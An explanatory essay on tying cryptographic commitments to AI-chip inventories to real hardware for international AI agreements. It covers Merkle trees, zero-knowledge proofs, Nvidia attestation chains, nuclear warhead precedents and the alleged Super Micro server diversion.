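# Binding cryptographic compute declarations to physical hardware

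## What is a committed compute declaration, and what does a proof about it show?

A compute declaration lists the AI chips that a state or company holds, with one record for each chip. AI chips are the specialised processors that developers use to train and run advanced AI models. The declarant draws up the list, vouches that it is correct and complete, and controls the hardware. The verifier checks the list, and might be a rival state or an international body. A declarant can hand its list over, or it can commit to the list cryptographically by publishing a short value that fixes every entry without revealing any of them. It can later prove facts about the hidden entries, for example that they number no more than a treaty allows. This procedure doesn't involve inspecting any chips, so a declarant could commit to a false list. Binding a declaration to physical hardware means finding evidence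 outside the list that ties its records to real machines.

Interest in such lists comes from proposals for international agreements to limit dangerous AI development, which mostly focus on hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight of these proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* and found that seven include a registry of chip locations. A typical proposal sets a compute threshold, an amount of computing power above which a violation becomes possible, and requires monitoring of every collection of chips above it. Most existing chips would come under the scheme when their owners join and declare them. One draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require its parties to accept continuous on-site checks of chip use at declared facilities.

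The number of chips matters because verifiers would check declarations against total compute. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a method in which the verifier measures the chip-hours a party's hardware has run and checks that the declared uses account for nearly all of them. Running 100,000 chips for a 30-day month uses 72 million chip-hours. If the party also ran 20,000 chips that the verifier did not know about, the verifier would miss 14.4 million chip-hours every month.

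A verifier can account for only some AI chips using public information. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but matched only 15% of the total to specific facilities. That leaves hundreds of thousands of chips, possibly millions, with no known owner. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would therefore begin with the owners' own reports or with monitoring at the factories. They advise tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres, partly because developers may be able to spread one training run across many modest sites.

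Declarants may have reasons for secrecy other than cheating. A list with sites and rack positions shows where a country's computing power is, and an enemy could use it to plan sabotage or an attack. A company's list would show competitors how many chips of each model it has bought. Scher and Thiergart say one advantage of remote location checks is that they might reveal only a chip's general location.

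### Sealed declarations in nuclear arms control

Nuclear negotiators met the same difficulty decades earlier. Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed in 1994 to exchange detailed information on their warhead stockpiles. The United States presented a draft agreement the next year, but Russia declined to discuss it, and another US draft in 2000 also failed. The US National Research Council's *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) sets out four levels of detail for a declaration, from a total count to a table listing each weapon's serial number, type, status and location. The council found no persuasive security reason for the five recognised nuclear-weapon states to hide their totals, but thought an exchange of itemised tables was unlikely to get serious attention soon.

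But a bare total is also the easiest declaration to falsify. And if two states wait until they trust each other to swap full tables, they lose the chance to check years of assembly and dismantling as it happens. The council proposed handing over the full table immediately, but sealed, which it compared to a sealed bid that the auctioneer can open only with the bidder's help. The declaring state could encrypt each row under its own key, or hand over a "message digest" of each row, a short fingerprint from which nobody can work out the contents. The other side would pick a few digests at random, ask for the rows behind them, confirm that rows and digests match, and send inspectors to look at the weapons. A state that wanted to hide even its total could pad the table with dummy rows.

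Later designs build on the digest method, and so does a committed compute declaration.

### Hashes, salts and commitments

A digest is the output of a hash function, a public procedure that turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces digests of 256 bits, or 32 bytes. Its digest of the letters "abc" begins ba7816bf in hexadecimal, and its digest of an empty input begins e3b0c442. Anyone who repeats the calculation gets the same result. A good hash function has preimage resistance, meaning that nobody can feasibly find an input that yields a given digest, and collision resistance, meaning that nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same digest. For SHA-256, finding a preimage by trial and error would take around 2<sup>256</sup> attempts, and finding a collision would take around 2<sup>128</sup>.

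A commitment relies on these properties. Suppose a declarant writes "Site 2 holds 30,000 chips", appends a long random string, hashes the result and publishes the digest. A year later, it reveals the sentence and the random string, and the verifier hashes them and compares the result with the published digest. The commitment is *binding* if the declarant cannot find a different sentence, such as one claiming 20,000 chips, that fits the same digest, which collision resistance ensures. The commitment is *hiding* if the verifier cannot learn the sentence from the digest before the declarant reveals it.

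Hiding depends on the random string, which cryptographers call a salt (the council called it a nonce). Records about chips follow a format and are predictable, so without a salt a verifier could guess them. Suppose the verifier knows a chip's serial number and model from old shipping papers, but not which of four sites, 5,000 rack positions and three statuses the record lists. That leaves 60,000 possible records. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) reports a laptop salting and committing to 100,000 items in 200 milliseconds. At that speed, the verifier could hash all 60,000 candidates in about an eighth of a second and find the one that matches. A secret salt of 256 random bits prevents this, because the verifier would have to guess the salt as well. *VeriRouter* (2026), which uses such commitments to check how an AI service routes its requests,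 specifies at least 252 bits of fresh randomness. The declarant needs a new salt for every record, because if records shared one, opening any of them would expose the others to guessing.

These guarantees last only as long as nobody finds a shortcut. In 2005, the council used SHA-1 as its example and reported no known deficiency in it. Researchers have since produced two different PDFs with the same SHA-1 digest (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018, *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*). A collision of that kind could let a declarant keep two versions of a record and open whichever suited it. SHA-256 is much more secure. It has 64 steps, and the practical preimage attacks in Wain's *Practical Preimages for 19- and 20-Step SHA-256 with Standard Padding* (2026) work on versions cut down to 19 or 20.

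AI has begun to contribute to this kind of attack. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and a better attack on a shortened form of the AES cipher. Neither affects systems in use. In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (2026), the cryptographer JP Aumasson expects established hash functions to hold because their designers left almost no mathematical structure to exploit. He makes an exception for the algebraic hash functions common in zero-knowledge systems, which do have such structure. A conventional hash function is therefore probably the better choice for a declaration meant to stay sealed for decades, even where proofs would take less computation with an algebraic one.

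Rival states may also distrust each other's cryptographic standards. In *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, Perry and Zhukov (2025) hash everything with both the American SHA-256 and a Russian function and concatenate the two digests, so the commitment stays binding as long as either function resists collisions. Concatenation does less for secrecy, because either digest could leak information about the committed data.

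### Merkle trees

A Merkle tree lets a declarant open records one at a time while publishing only one short value. If the declarant published a single digest of the whole list instead, it could only open all the records or none. Publishing a separate digest for each record would allow individual openings, but anyone could count the digests.

Suppose a declarant has four records, A, B, C and D, each with its own salt. It hashes each record with its salt, joins the hashes of A and B and hashes the pair, and does the same for C and D. It then joins and hashes those two results to get the root, which is the only value it publishes. To open C, the declarant sends the verifier C with its salt, the hash of D, and the combined hash of A and B. The verifier hashes C with its salt, joins the result to the hash of D and hashes again, then joins that to the combined hash of A and B and hashes once more.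 If the result equals the published root, C was in the list when the declarant committed to it. The verifier learns nothing usable about the other three records, because their salts protect them from guessing.

Each level of the tree adds one hash to the opening. The number of levels is the base-2 logarithm of the number of records, rounded up, so doubling the list adds only one hash. Philippe and colleagues applied this structure to treaty declarations in a proposal for North Korea's nuclear sites.

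### Zero-knowledge proofs

A declarant who wants to prove something about the whole list, such as its total, without revealing any of it needs a zero-knowledge proof, because opening records one at a time would reveal them. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985.

In a familiar illustration of a zero-knowledge proof, a prover tries to convince a colour-blind verifier that two otherwise identical balls, one red and one green, differ in colour. The verifier holds both behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks the prover whether she swapped. A prover who can see the colours always knows. If the balls were the same colour, he could only guess, and he would get through 20 rounds about once in a million attempts. The verifier becomes convinced that the balls differ without learning which is red. In such a proof, a prover with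 a false claim almost always fails (*soundness*), and the verifier learns nothing beyond the truth of the claim (*zero knowledge*).

Modern versions replace the rounds with one short file that the prover computes and the verifier can check quickly. Perry and Zhukov date the first efficient form to 2013. Their own system attaches such a proof to each new entry in a warhead's history. The proof shows that the entry obeys the treaty's rules, such as those on permitted travel times, without revealing the entry. Many of these proof systems need public parameters generated in advance, and anyone who secretly kept the random numbers used to generate them could forge proofs. Rival states would have to generate the parameters jointly or choose a system that doesn't need them.

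### A declaration of 100,000 chips

Suppose a declarant has agreed to a cap of 120,000 AI chips. It declares 100,000, at four sites that hold 40,000, 30,000, 20,000 and 10,000. Each chip gets a record of six fields:

| Field | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Device identifier | 7F3A-0091-22C4 |
| Model | Accelerator type A |
| Site | Site 2 |
| Rack position | Hall 3, rack 118, slot 6 |
| Status | Installed |
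| Salt | 32 random bytes |

The declarant hashes each record, including its salt, to make a leaf of a Merkle tree. The tree needs 17 levels, which give 131,072 leaves, because 16 would give only 65,536. The declarant fills the 31,072 spare leaves with dummy records that have their own salts and whose hashes look like the rest. It should also shuffle the records before building the tree, because if they were ordered by site, the position of an opened record would reveal something about how many chips each site holds. It then computes the 32-byte root and publishes it.

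To open one record later, the declarant sends the record, its position and 17 hashes of 32 bytes each (544 bytes in total). The verifier uses them to recompute the root. If it matches the committed root, the record has been in the list since the day of the commitment.

The cap calls for a zero-knowledge proof. The visible size of the tree cannot settle the matter, because 131,072 places leave room for a list that breaks the limit. Write *C* for the published root, *H* for the hash function and *r<sub>i</sub>* for the record at place *i*, and let *c*(*r<sub>i</sub>*) be 1 if that record describes a chip and 0 if it is a dummy. A valid proof of "total at most 120,000" establishes that the declarant knows records *r*<sub>1</sub> to *r*<sub>131,072</sub> for which

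$$\mathrm{MerkleRoot}\big(H(r_1),\dots,H(r_{131072})\big)=C \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{i=1}^{131072} c(r_i)\le 120{,}000.$$

The proof must show that the declarant knows a suitable list, not just that one exists. A hash function maps a vast number of possible inputs to 256 bits, so lists with all sorts of totals presumably exist that would produce the same root, and a proof that some suitable list exists would show almost nothing. But nobody can feasibly find a second list for a root already published, so the list the declarant knows is the one it committed to. The verifier learns that the declarant knows a list that matches the published commitment and sums to no more than the cap. It does not learn whether the total is 100,000 or 119,999, how many sites there are, or which models they hold.

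## How can every proof check out while the declaration is false?

A valid proof can show that a declarant's list contains at most 120,000 chips even if the list is false. Neither computing nor checking the proof involves inspecting the declared chips, so both steps work the same way for made-up records as for true ones.

### Why better cryptography cannot close the gap

Write *R* for the committed list with its salts, *C* for the published commitment and *P* for the condition that the declarant wants to prove, such as the cap. A valid proof π establishes that the declarant knows a list *R* for which

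$$\mathrm{Commit}(R)=C \quad\text{and}\quad P(R)\ \text{is true}.$$

*W* is the set of AI chips that the declarant actually holds. The declaration is true only if *R* describes *W*, but *W* does not appear in the statement.

A declarant could hold exactly the chips in *R*, commit to *R* and prove *P*. It could also hold a different set of chips, but commit to the same *R* with the same salts and compute the same proof. The verifier would receive identical *C* and π in both cases, so any procedure for checking them that accepts the honest declaration must also accept the false one.

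A longer hash, or a proof system with no chance of error, would not solve this problem. Such improvements stop a declarant from proving something untrue about *R*, but a declarant with a false list doesn't need to do that, because the list does satisfy *P*.

The verifier could make *P* stricter, for example by also requiring that no two records share an identifier or a rack position and that no site hold more chips than its floor space allows. These conditions catch careless lies, but the declarant knows them in advance and can privately test and revise its invented records until they pass.

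To do better, *P* would have to depend on data that the declarant cannot invent, such as a signature made with a key that only a genuine chip holds. A zero-knowledge proof could confirm that every record has such a signature without revealing any of them. The link to the hardware would then come from the chip and from whoever vouched for its key. Such evidence from outside the committed data is called an anchor. Without anchors, the connection between *W* and *R* depends entirely on how the declarant compiled the list.

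### False records and missing records

A declaration can be false in several ways:

| Falsehood | What the verifier would find with full access | Property that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Absent chip | The rack position is empty or holds a non-working replica | Correctness |
| Wrong model | The chip is more powerful than the model in the record | Correctness |
| One chip behind two records | Two records, but only one chip to show for them | Correctness |
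| Outdated record | The chip was there on the day of the commitment but has since moved | Correctness |
| Omitted chip | A working chip has no record | Completeness |

A declaration is *correct* if every record accurately describes a real chip, and *complete* if it includes every chip it should.

A declarant might list a chip at one site to hide that it is being used at another. If a treaty required cuts, the declarant could also list chips that never existed and later take credit for scrapping them. If a limit applies to total computing power, the declarant could record a new chip as an older model so that it uses less of the allowance. Requiring a proof that all identifiers differ gives some protection against listing a chip twice, but the declarant can get around this by giving the same chip two identifiers, at least one of which is false.

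An outdated record will often have an innocent explanation. A commitment describes the hardware at one moment, and technicians later replace parts that fail. An agreement therefore needs a deadline for the declarant to report changes. Without one, a verifier who finds an empty slot cannot tell whether the declarant lied or was late to update the record.

Correctness and completeness can fail separately. A declarant that owns 130,000 chips and accurately lists ten of them has made a correct but incomplete declaration. A declarant that lists every serial number the manufacturer ever issued has left nothing out, but most of its records are false. Inspectors can estimate how many records are false by visiting the addresses listed in a random sample of them. That sample can't include chips that have no record, so to find those, a verifier needs another source that lists or detects chips, such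 as factory records.

The number of chips the declarant actually holds is

$$N_{\text{actual}} = N_{\text{declared}} - F + U,$$

where *F* is the number of records with no chip of their own behind them and *U* is the number of chips with no record. A cap proof limits only *N*<sub>declared</sub>.

### The 100,000-chip declaration, falsified

Suppose the declarant that committed to 100,000 chips at four sites, under a cap of 120,000, has non-working replicas in 2,000 of the rack positions at Site 2. The originals are running at an undeclared fifth site, along with 30,000 chips that have no records.

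| Chips | Number |
|---|---|
| Working at their declared positions | 98,000 |
| Declared at Site 2, but working at the fifth site | 2,000 |
| Never declared | 30,000 |
| **Actual total** | **130,000** |

The 2,000 originals exist, so *F* is zero. Their records list the wrong locations, which violates correctness without changing the total. The 30,000 undeclared chips violate completeness and put the declarant 10,000 over the cap.

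Every cryptographic check still passes. The declarant can open any of its 100,000 records, including the 2,000 that lead to replicas, and the hashes will reproduce the published root. The records sum to 100,000, so the cap proof verifies. The declarant could not have proved the cap with a truthful list, which would contain 130,000 chips.

The fifth site's 32,000 chips can supply about 23 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, none of which appear in the verifier's accounts. If the verifier measured the work done at the four declared sites, the replicas would show up as a 2% shortfall, which the declarant could attribute to maintenance.

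### The Super Micro case

US prosecutors allege that smugglers used replicas in much this way. In March 2026 they charged three people linked to Super Micro Computer, a Californian company that builds AI servers: Wally Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Steven Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, an outside broker. According to *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, 2026), they directed a Southeast Asian company to order servers as if for its own use, then had the servers sent on to China without the export licences that US law requires. The buyer, which prosecutors call Company-1, bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025.

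Super Micro's compliance team paused shipments and began audits as the orders grew, according to a summary of the indictment, *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*. EconoTimes reports in *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) that the team recorded 2,107 servers during an audit in August 2025. At eight chips per server, a common configuration, that would be 16,856 chips. Prosecutors allege that the auditors saw non-working replicas and that the real servers had already gone to China. They also allege that one auditor was not at the warehouse. KEYT, a local news outlet, reports the indictment's claim that this auditor was enjoying entertainment paid for by Company-1 while Sun supplied photos and videos of the staged servers.

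A US Commerce Department officer inspected the purchases in December 2025. Prosecutors say that Sun and another broker prepared for the visit by setting out some of the same replicas, with serial-number labels moved onto them, and that surveillance cameras filmed the preparations. The indictment also accuses Sun of making false statements to the officer, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026).

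Much of this is still alleged. Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts covering export-control violations, smuggling, defrauding the United States and obstructing justice. *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he pleaded under a deal with prosecutors and admitted helping to divert servers. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang has not appeared in court. Sun's plea does not prove the case against either of them, and it does not by itself confirm the count of 2,107 or every detail of the audit.

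Reports differ on the dates. EconoTimes gives 12 November for Sun's plea agreement, but AsiaOne and Constantin had both described the plea by 10 October, so he can't have first entered it in November. Liaw's trial was originally due to start on 2 November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware (*Supermicro co-founder pleads not guilty to smuggling billions of dollars of Nvidia*). Patel (2026), in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, says the court moved it to March 2027. The most recent of these reports, published by EconoTimes on 1 December, says Liaw is due in court on 3 May 2027 but not whether that is for the trial. It says Sun will be sentenced on 8 September 2027.

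If the allegations are true, people inspected the hardware in person without exposing the false record, because the objects and labels matched their list. A cryptographic commitment to Super Micro's customer records would have matched too. Switching on a few randomly chosen servers would have exposed the replicas, because they did not work.

Super Micro may also have believed its own records. In *A Letter from CEO Charles Liang* (2026), its chief executive wrote that the scheme had deceived the company's compliance team as well as federal authorities. A declarant could likewise commit in good faith to a list that its staff or customers had falsified.

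### What a commitment does achieve

A commitment cannot stop a declarant from lying, but it dates the false claim and keeps the declarant from changing it later, which matters if someone finds the hardware. Suppose inspectors find chip 7F3A-0091-22C4 in a building the declarant never mentioned, and ask the declarant to open the record for that identifier. If the record places the chip at Site 2, hall 3, rack 118, the inspectors have evidence that the declarant vouched for that position on the day it published the root. Anyone with the root can check the opening, so other governments don't have to take the inspectors' word for what the declaration contained. Without a commitment, the declarant could write a new list that included the building and claim it was the original.

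The declarant might instead refuse to answer, or say that it has no record for the chip, which amounts to admitting an omission. The inspectors cannot search the tree themselves because the salts hide the contents of every record, whether honest or false. An agreement must therefore require the declarant either to open the record or to prove in zero knowledge that the list does not contain the chip's identifier, and it must treat a refusal as a violation.

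The declarant could also claim that the chip moved after the commitment. More frequent commitments limit this excuse. If the declarant has to commit to a new root every week, the excuse can cover at most a week's movements.

Commitments also help with planned inspections. Once the root is public, the declarant cannot adjust its records after learning which racks the inspectors have chosen. In the falsified example, it has to maintain convincing replicas at the 2,000 positions it named. But all the verifiers need to hold the same root, or the declarant could commit to different lists for different governments.

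### Perry and Zhukov's warhead passports

Perry and Zhukov extend the single commitment into a running history. In their scheme, each nuclear warhead has a "passport", a series of entries that record events such as transport, maintenance and dismantlement. An entry gives the time, place, status, components, operation and staff responsible, along with the hash of the warhead's previous entry. Changing an old entry would change its hash and break the link to the next one. After each event, the state that owns the warhead sends the other side a commitment to the new entry and its zero-knowledge proof. The commitments look unrelated, so the other side cannot tell which warhead an entry concerns, or even how many warheads there are.

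At agreed intervals, each side picks some of the other's commitments and asks to see particular fields. In one of the paper's examples, the United States marks a warhead at the Pantex plant in Texas as inactive and later records maintenance on it. Russia challenges the maintenance entry and learns the operation, the location and the hash of the previous entry. Russia now knows that the two commitments belong to the same warhead, and can infer that the warhead was already at Pantex when the earlier entry was made, because the rules require a transport entry for any move.

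The rules also expose irregularities. In another example, a blizzard adds 24 hours to a rail journey that should take 72 to 80 hours. Russia cannot produce the usual proof, so it has to flag an exception and explain it. The United States can accept the explanation or take the matter to a joint commission.

The same design could work for AI chips without requiring too much computing. The prototype took about 37 minutes to compute each proof, and the other side could check it in under 25 milliseconds. If each of 100,000 chips had one reportable event a year, about seven machines like the one in the test, running continuously, could produce all the proofs.

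A passport makes a false record harder to sustain but does almost nothing to deter leaving a chip out. The declarant with 2,000 replicas would have to invent a history of repairs and movements for each one, keep every history within the rules and answer challenges about it for years. A chip that never receives a passport needs no invented history and generates no entries that could contradict other records.

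### Does the case for honest records carry over to AI chips?

Perry and Zhukov acknowledge that any such system depends on accurate source data. They propose taking the data from the databases the two countries already use to manage their warheads (DIAMONDS in the United States and AICMS in Russia). They argue that both countries have strong reasons to keep these databases accurate. A state that loses track of a warhead risks theft, unauthorised use or terrorism. Foreign satellites and signal intercepts might also expose a mismatch between the records and reality, which would damage the state's credibility.

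This is a good reason to think that each state knows where its warheads are, but a weaker reason to think it will commit to what it knows. A government could run its arsenal from an accurate database and make its commitments from an edited copy. Perry and Zhukov object that a fake second database would be a burden to maintain. That is true if the government invents records, but omitting them adds little work because the second database is just the first with some rows deleted.

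The argument also relies too heavily on the threat of exposure by foreign intelligence. The same paper argues for warhead passports partly on the grounds that satellites cannot distinguish nuclear from conventional equipment and that human sources are prone to deception. If intelligence alone could deter false warhead records, the passports would add much less.

Losing track of an AI chip is expensive for its owner but far less dangerous than losing track of a warhead. Large operators still have commercial reasons to know which chips they have, since they need to schedule work, bill customers and arrange repairs. Their software can also detect a working chip automatically, which nobody can do with a warhead in a bunker. A cloud company's internal record of the chips it is running may therefore be very accurate. These reasons apply much less to chips in storage, in transit or held by a reseller.

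Chips, unlike warheads, also have a market. The Next Web's *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China* reports that servers with Nvidia's B300 chips have sold in China for roughly double their US price. That gives employees, brokers and customers a reason to falsify records even when the declarant wants accurate ones. Focus Taiwan reports that prosecutors in the Taiwanese case allege the defendants sought Nvidia's approval for an order of 130 servers while concealing that the telecoms company involved lacked the electricity and bandwidth to run them. The sellers' own rules called for site inspections for orders of more than eight servers. According to EconoTimes, prosecutors allege that 74 of the 130 servers reached China.

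Ownership of AI chips is also more scattered than ownership of nuclear weapons. Each nuclear power in Perry and Zhukov's scheme has one national inventory, but a state declaring its AI chips would have to merge the records of many companies, each with its own customers, errors and secrets, so it might compile the list honestly and still get it wrong.

Foreign intelligence agencies probably also have less evidence. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre, but not how many chips it contains or whether a warehouse holds AI servers. The agencies presumably know more than public researchers, who cannot locate most frontier AI chips, but a declarant considering a hidden site of 32,000 chips might well risk detection.

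The argument applies best to chips that a large operator uses every day, because the operator's business depends on accurate records of them. A verifier could require commitments to scheduling, billing and repair records as well as to the declaration, so that a false entry would have to agree with all of them. The argument helps very little with chips that a state has decided to hide. Even for warheads, Perry and Zhukov expect their scheme to operate alongside on-site inspections and technical monitoring.

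## What can a chip prove about itself?

Many AI chips contain a secret key, installed by the manufacturer, which the chip can use to sign a statement about its identity and software. A verifier can check the signature remotely. This procedure, called attestation, could tie a committed declaration to physical hardware. A warhead can't sign such a statement, so a verifier has only the owner's paperwork and whatever inspectors can see.

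A signer produces digital signatures with a private key, which stays secret. Anyone can use the related public key to check those signatures, but not to produce them. A valid signature shows that the signer had the private key, but not that the key is inside an AI chip, since any laptop can generate a key pair. The verifier therefore also needs a certificate, signed by the manufacturer, confirming that a particular public key belongs to a particular chip.

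### How an Nvidia chip signs a report

Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed the attestation process on the H100, a data-centre graphics processing unit (GPU) from Nvidia's Hopper generation. Nvidia publishes few details, so they intercepted exchanges between its software and the chip and compared them with Nvidia's patents and talks. They could not determine some details, including which of the chip's internal security processors handles attestation. According to Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example*, the process is identical for a single chip of the newer Blackwell generation.

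At the factory, Nvidia burns a unique private identity key into fuses in each chip, where nobody can alter it, and issues a certificate for the matching public key. Only one security processor inside the chip can read the private key.

When the chip starts up, it authenticates its firmware (the low-level software that controls the hardware) and hashes parts of it. These hashes are called measurements. The chip then combines some of the measurements with the secret in its fuses to derive a second key pair, the attestation key, and signs a certificate for it with the identity key. The attestation key signs the reports that go to verifiers. Different firmware leads to a different attestation key, so a chip with altered firmware cannot keep using its old key.

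The verifier now has a chain of five certificates to check, which runs from Nvidia down to the key that signs the report:

| Certificate | Where the verifier gets it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Its own stored copy | Represents Nvidia's authority over the whole chain |
| Model | Nvidia's driver | Covers the chip model |
| Provisioner | Nvidia's driver | Vouches for the device identity certificate |
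| Device identity | The chip | Identifies one genuine Nvidia chip |
| Attestation | The chip | Vouches for the key that signs reports |

The verifier uses a root certificate that it already holds and discards any copy supplied by the driver, the software that operates the chip. It does this because the declarant controls the machine that runs the driver, and could substitute its own root with a forged chain below it.

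The verifier also checks with Nvidia whether it has revoked any of the certificates, which a manufacturer might do after a key leaks. Nvidia launched this revocation service in July 2023, starting with the H100, according to Nvidia's *Releases*.

If the chain passes, the verifier requests a report and supplies a nonce, a fresh random number that the chip must include in it. The report contains 64 measurement records, each with the hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. It also identifies the driver and firmware versions. The verifier fetches Nvidia's reference values for those versions and compares them with the measurements.

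Nvidia's *GPU Claims* sets out the findings in the result. They show whether the nonce matches, whether each certificate is valid, expired or revoked, and whether the measurements agree with the reference values. They also give the chip's hardware model and unique identifier, and show whether its debugging facilities are enabled.

A genuine chip can fail a check even when nobody is cheating. On some Hopper chips, Nvidia deals with faulty memory by permanently switching off the affected channel, which changes the measurements, and Nvidia warns that older drivers do not recognise the change. A verifier should therefore treat a bad measurement differently from a bad signature. If the signature and certificates are valid but a measurement is wrong, the chip is probably genuine, but the verifier still does not know what it is running.

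Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* advises customers to stop using a chip whose certificate has been revoked and get a replacement. That is sensible for a customer, but the old chip can still compute, so it should still count towards a treaty's cap. An agreement would need some other way to check it, such as an inspection.

### Linking the key to a committed record

The six-field record in the 100,000-chip example needs a seventh field, the hash of the chip's public identity key. The identity key stays the same for the life of the chip, while a firmware update would change the attestation key and could put every record out of date at once. The declarant would use software to collect the identity certificates from its chips, hash the public keys, and build the Merkle tree as before, with a salt in each record.

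The check then goes as follows:

1. The declarant publishes the Merkle root.
2. The verifier picks records at random, and the declarant opens them.
3. The verifier sends a different nonce for each chosen record.
4. The chip signs a report containing the nonce, and the declarant returns it with the chip's certificates.
5. The verifier checks the report, the certificates and the record against each other.

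Write *k<sub>i</sub>* for the key hash in record *i*, *n* for the nonce and *m* for the measurements. Let Ver(*pk*, *x*, *σ*) equal 1 when *σ* is a valid signature on *x* under the public key *pk*. After confirming that the Merkle opening is correct and that Nvidia's certificates cover the identity key, the verifier requires

$$H(pk_{\text{id}})=k_i,\qquad \mathrm{Ver}(pk_{\text{id}},\,pk_{\text{att}},\,\sigma_{\text{cert}})=1,\qquad \mathrm{Ver}(pk_{\text{att}},\,(n,m),\,\sigma_{\text{report}})=1.$$

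The first condition ties the committed record to the identity key, the second ties the identity key to the attestation key, and the third ties the attestation key to an answer nobody could have prepared in advance. The verifier also compares the hardware model in the result with the one in the record. This would expose a declarant that listed a powerful chip as a weaker one to use less of its allowance, if Nvidia's model labels distinguish the two.

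As with planned inspections, the verifier must not reveal its choice of records until the root is public. The nonce prevents the declarant from saving one report from each chip, selling the chips, and sending the saved reports whenever someone asks.

Certificates alone would not be enough either, because they are not secret. A declarant could copy them from chips it once owned or from a customer's chips. A zero-knowledge proof that every record contains a properly certified key would therefore show only that Nvidia made that many chips. The signed nonce shows that the declarant can get a response from the chip today.

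### Replicas and double entries

Suppose the verifier picks the record for Site 2, hall 3, rack 118, slot 6, and the slot contains an empty casing with the right serial number on its label. Such labels allegedly satisfied the people who inspected Super Micro's servers. The casing has no private key, so it cannot sign the nonce. If the declarant has no access to the original chip, it cannot return a valid signature.

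The declarant might say that the chip has broken down. In a fleet of 100,000, some chips will always be broken, so the excuse is plausible once or twice. An agreement should let inspectors examine any chip that the declarant reports as broken, because otherwise the declarant could use the same excuse for every replica.

Chips in storage also need a rule. Intel, whose attestation service handles evidence from Nvidia's chips, specifies that the driver must be running on the same server as the chip, so a stored chip cannot attest until someone installs it. The declarant could install and power up the stored chips that the verifier picks, or inspectors could look at them in person.

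A declarant might list one chip in two records. If it uses the same key hash in both, it cannot produce a zero-knowledge proof that all the key hashes in the list differ, which the verifier can demand. If it uses a different hash in the second record, that record will fail if the verifier picks it. If the declarant made up the second key, Nvidia never certified it. If it copied the key from someone else's chip, the certificates are genuine but the declarant cannot sign the nonce.

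A declarant can therefore no longer add a record by inventing a serial number, because each extra record needs another chip that Nvidia made and that the declarant can use. Moving one chip quickly from rack to rack doesn't create extra records, because the chip keeps the same identity.

These checks can also run often. Nvidia's data centre monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, checks the integrity of each supported chip daily or on demand. A verifier could presumably challenge chips as often, although each opened record reveals some confidential information.

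### What a valid report leaves open

A valid report does not prove where the chip is. The chip's certificates and measurements don't depend on its location, so it would produce an equally valid report from a declared site or a secret one. One optional field in the report lists the chip's connections to the switches that link GPUs together, and in Nvidia's GB200 systems the switches can have their own identity keys, according to Nvidia's *Switch System Attestation View*. That might help a verifier confirm that a group of chips belongs to one machine, but the whole machine could still be somewhere other than the declared site.

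The declarant with replicas at Site 2 can exploit this. When the verifier challenges a replica, the declarant can forward the nonce to the original at the undeclared fifth site, collect the signed report and send it back. The key hash, certificates and signature will all be correct, so attestation would not expose any of the 2,000 replicas.

Relaying is also a problem for ordinary users of attestation. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden examined a protocol that lets a user check which software a remote server is running, but not which machine it is, before sending it data. They tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the network connection, and none stopped an attacker from passing off a compromised machine as the one the user had checked, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026).

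Attestation still makes it harder to keep passing off replicas as the original chips when the originals have left the declarant's control. If the Super Micro allegations are true, whoever set up the replicas could have passed a signed challenge only if the servers' new owners in China had kept the chips available and answered on request, perhaps for years. A state hiding chips from a rival could answer from the hidden chips itself, because it controls both sites. Detecting this requires evidence of where the answer came from, which location checks or hardware fingerprints might provide.

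Attestation also does not reveal the 30,000 undeclared chips, because the verifier chooses which chips to challenge from the declaration. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes the same gap in a more ambitious scheme, in which chips would sign certificates about the work they do. As a remedy, it suggests tamper-proof chips that would not run prohibited workloads even at a secret site. Such chips would make an omission less dangerous without revealing it, and the paper acknowledges that tamper-proofing faces major technical challenges.

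Some chips may have no usable key. Nvidia introduced its confidential-computing features for GPUs with the Hopper generation, so older chips may need different treatment, and other makers' chips would need their own keys and certificates. Scher and Thiergart describe an add-on security mechanism that inspectors could fit to existing chips. If the add-on has its own key, a signature identifies the add-on rather than the chip, so inspectors would have to attach it in a way that kept the declarant from moving it to another chip without leaving traces.

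Until such devices exist, the declaration could mark keyless chips as a separate class for inspectors to check in person. The parties should agree in advance which models have keys. The declarant could then prove in zero knowledge that every record for one of those models contains a key hash. The declarant might still list a Blackwell chip as an older keyless model to avoid the challenge, so inspectors should check keyless records at a higher rate than others.

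### When the declarant owns the building

Everything so far assumes that private keys stay inside the chips. Researchers with physical access have extracted attestation keys from current server processors. According to SecurityWeek, they say their attack also breaks Nvidia's GPU attestation, which relies on those processors in confidential computing.

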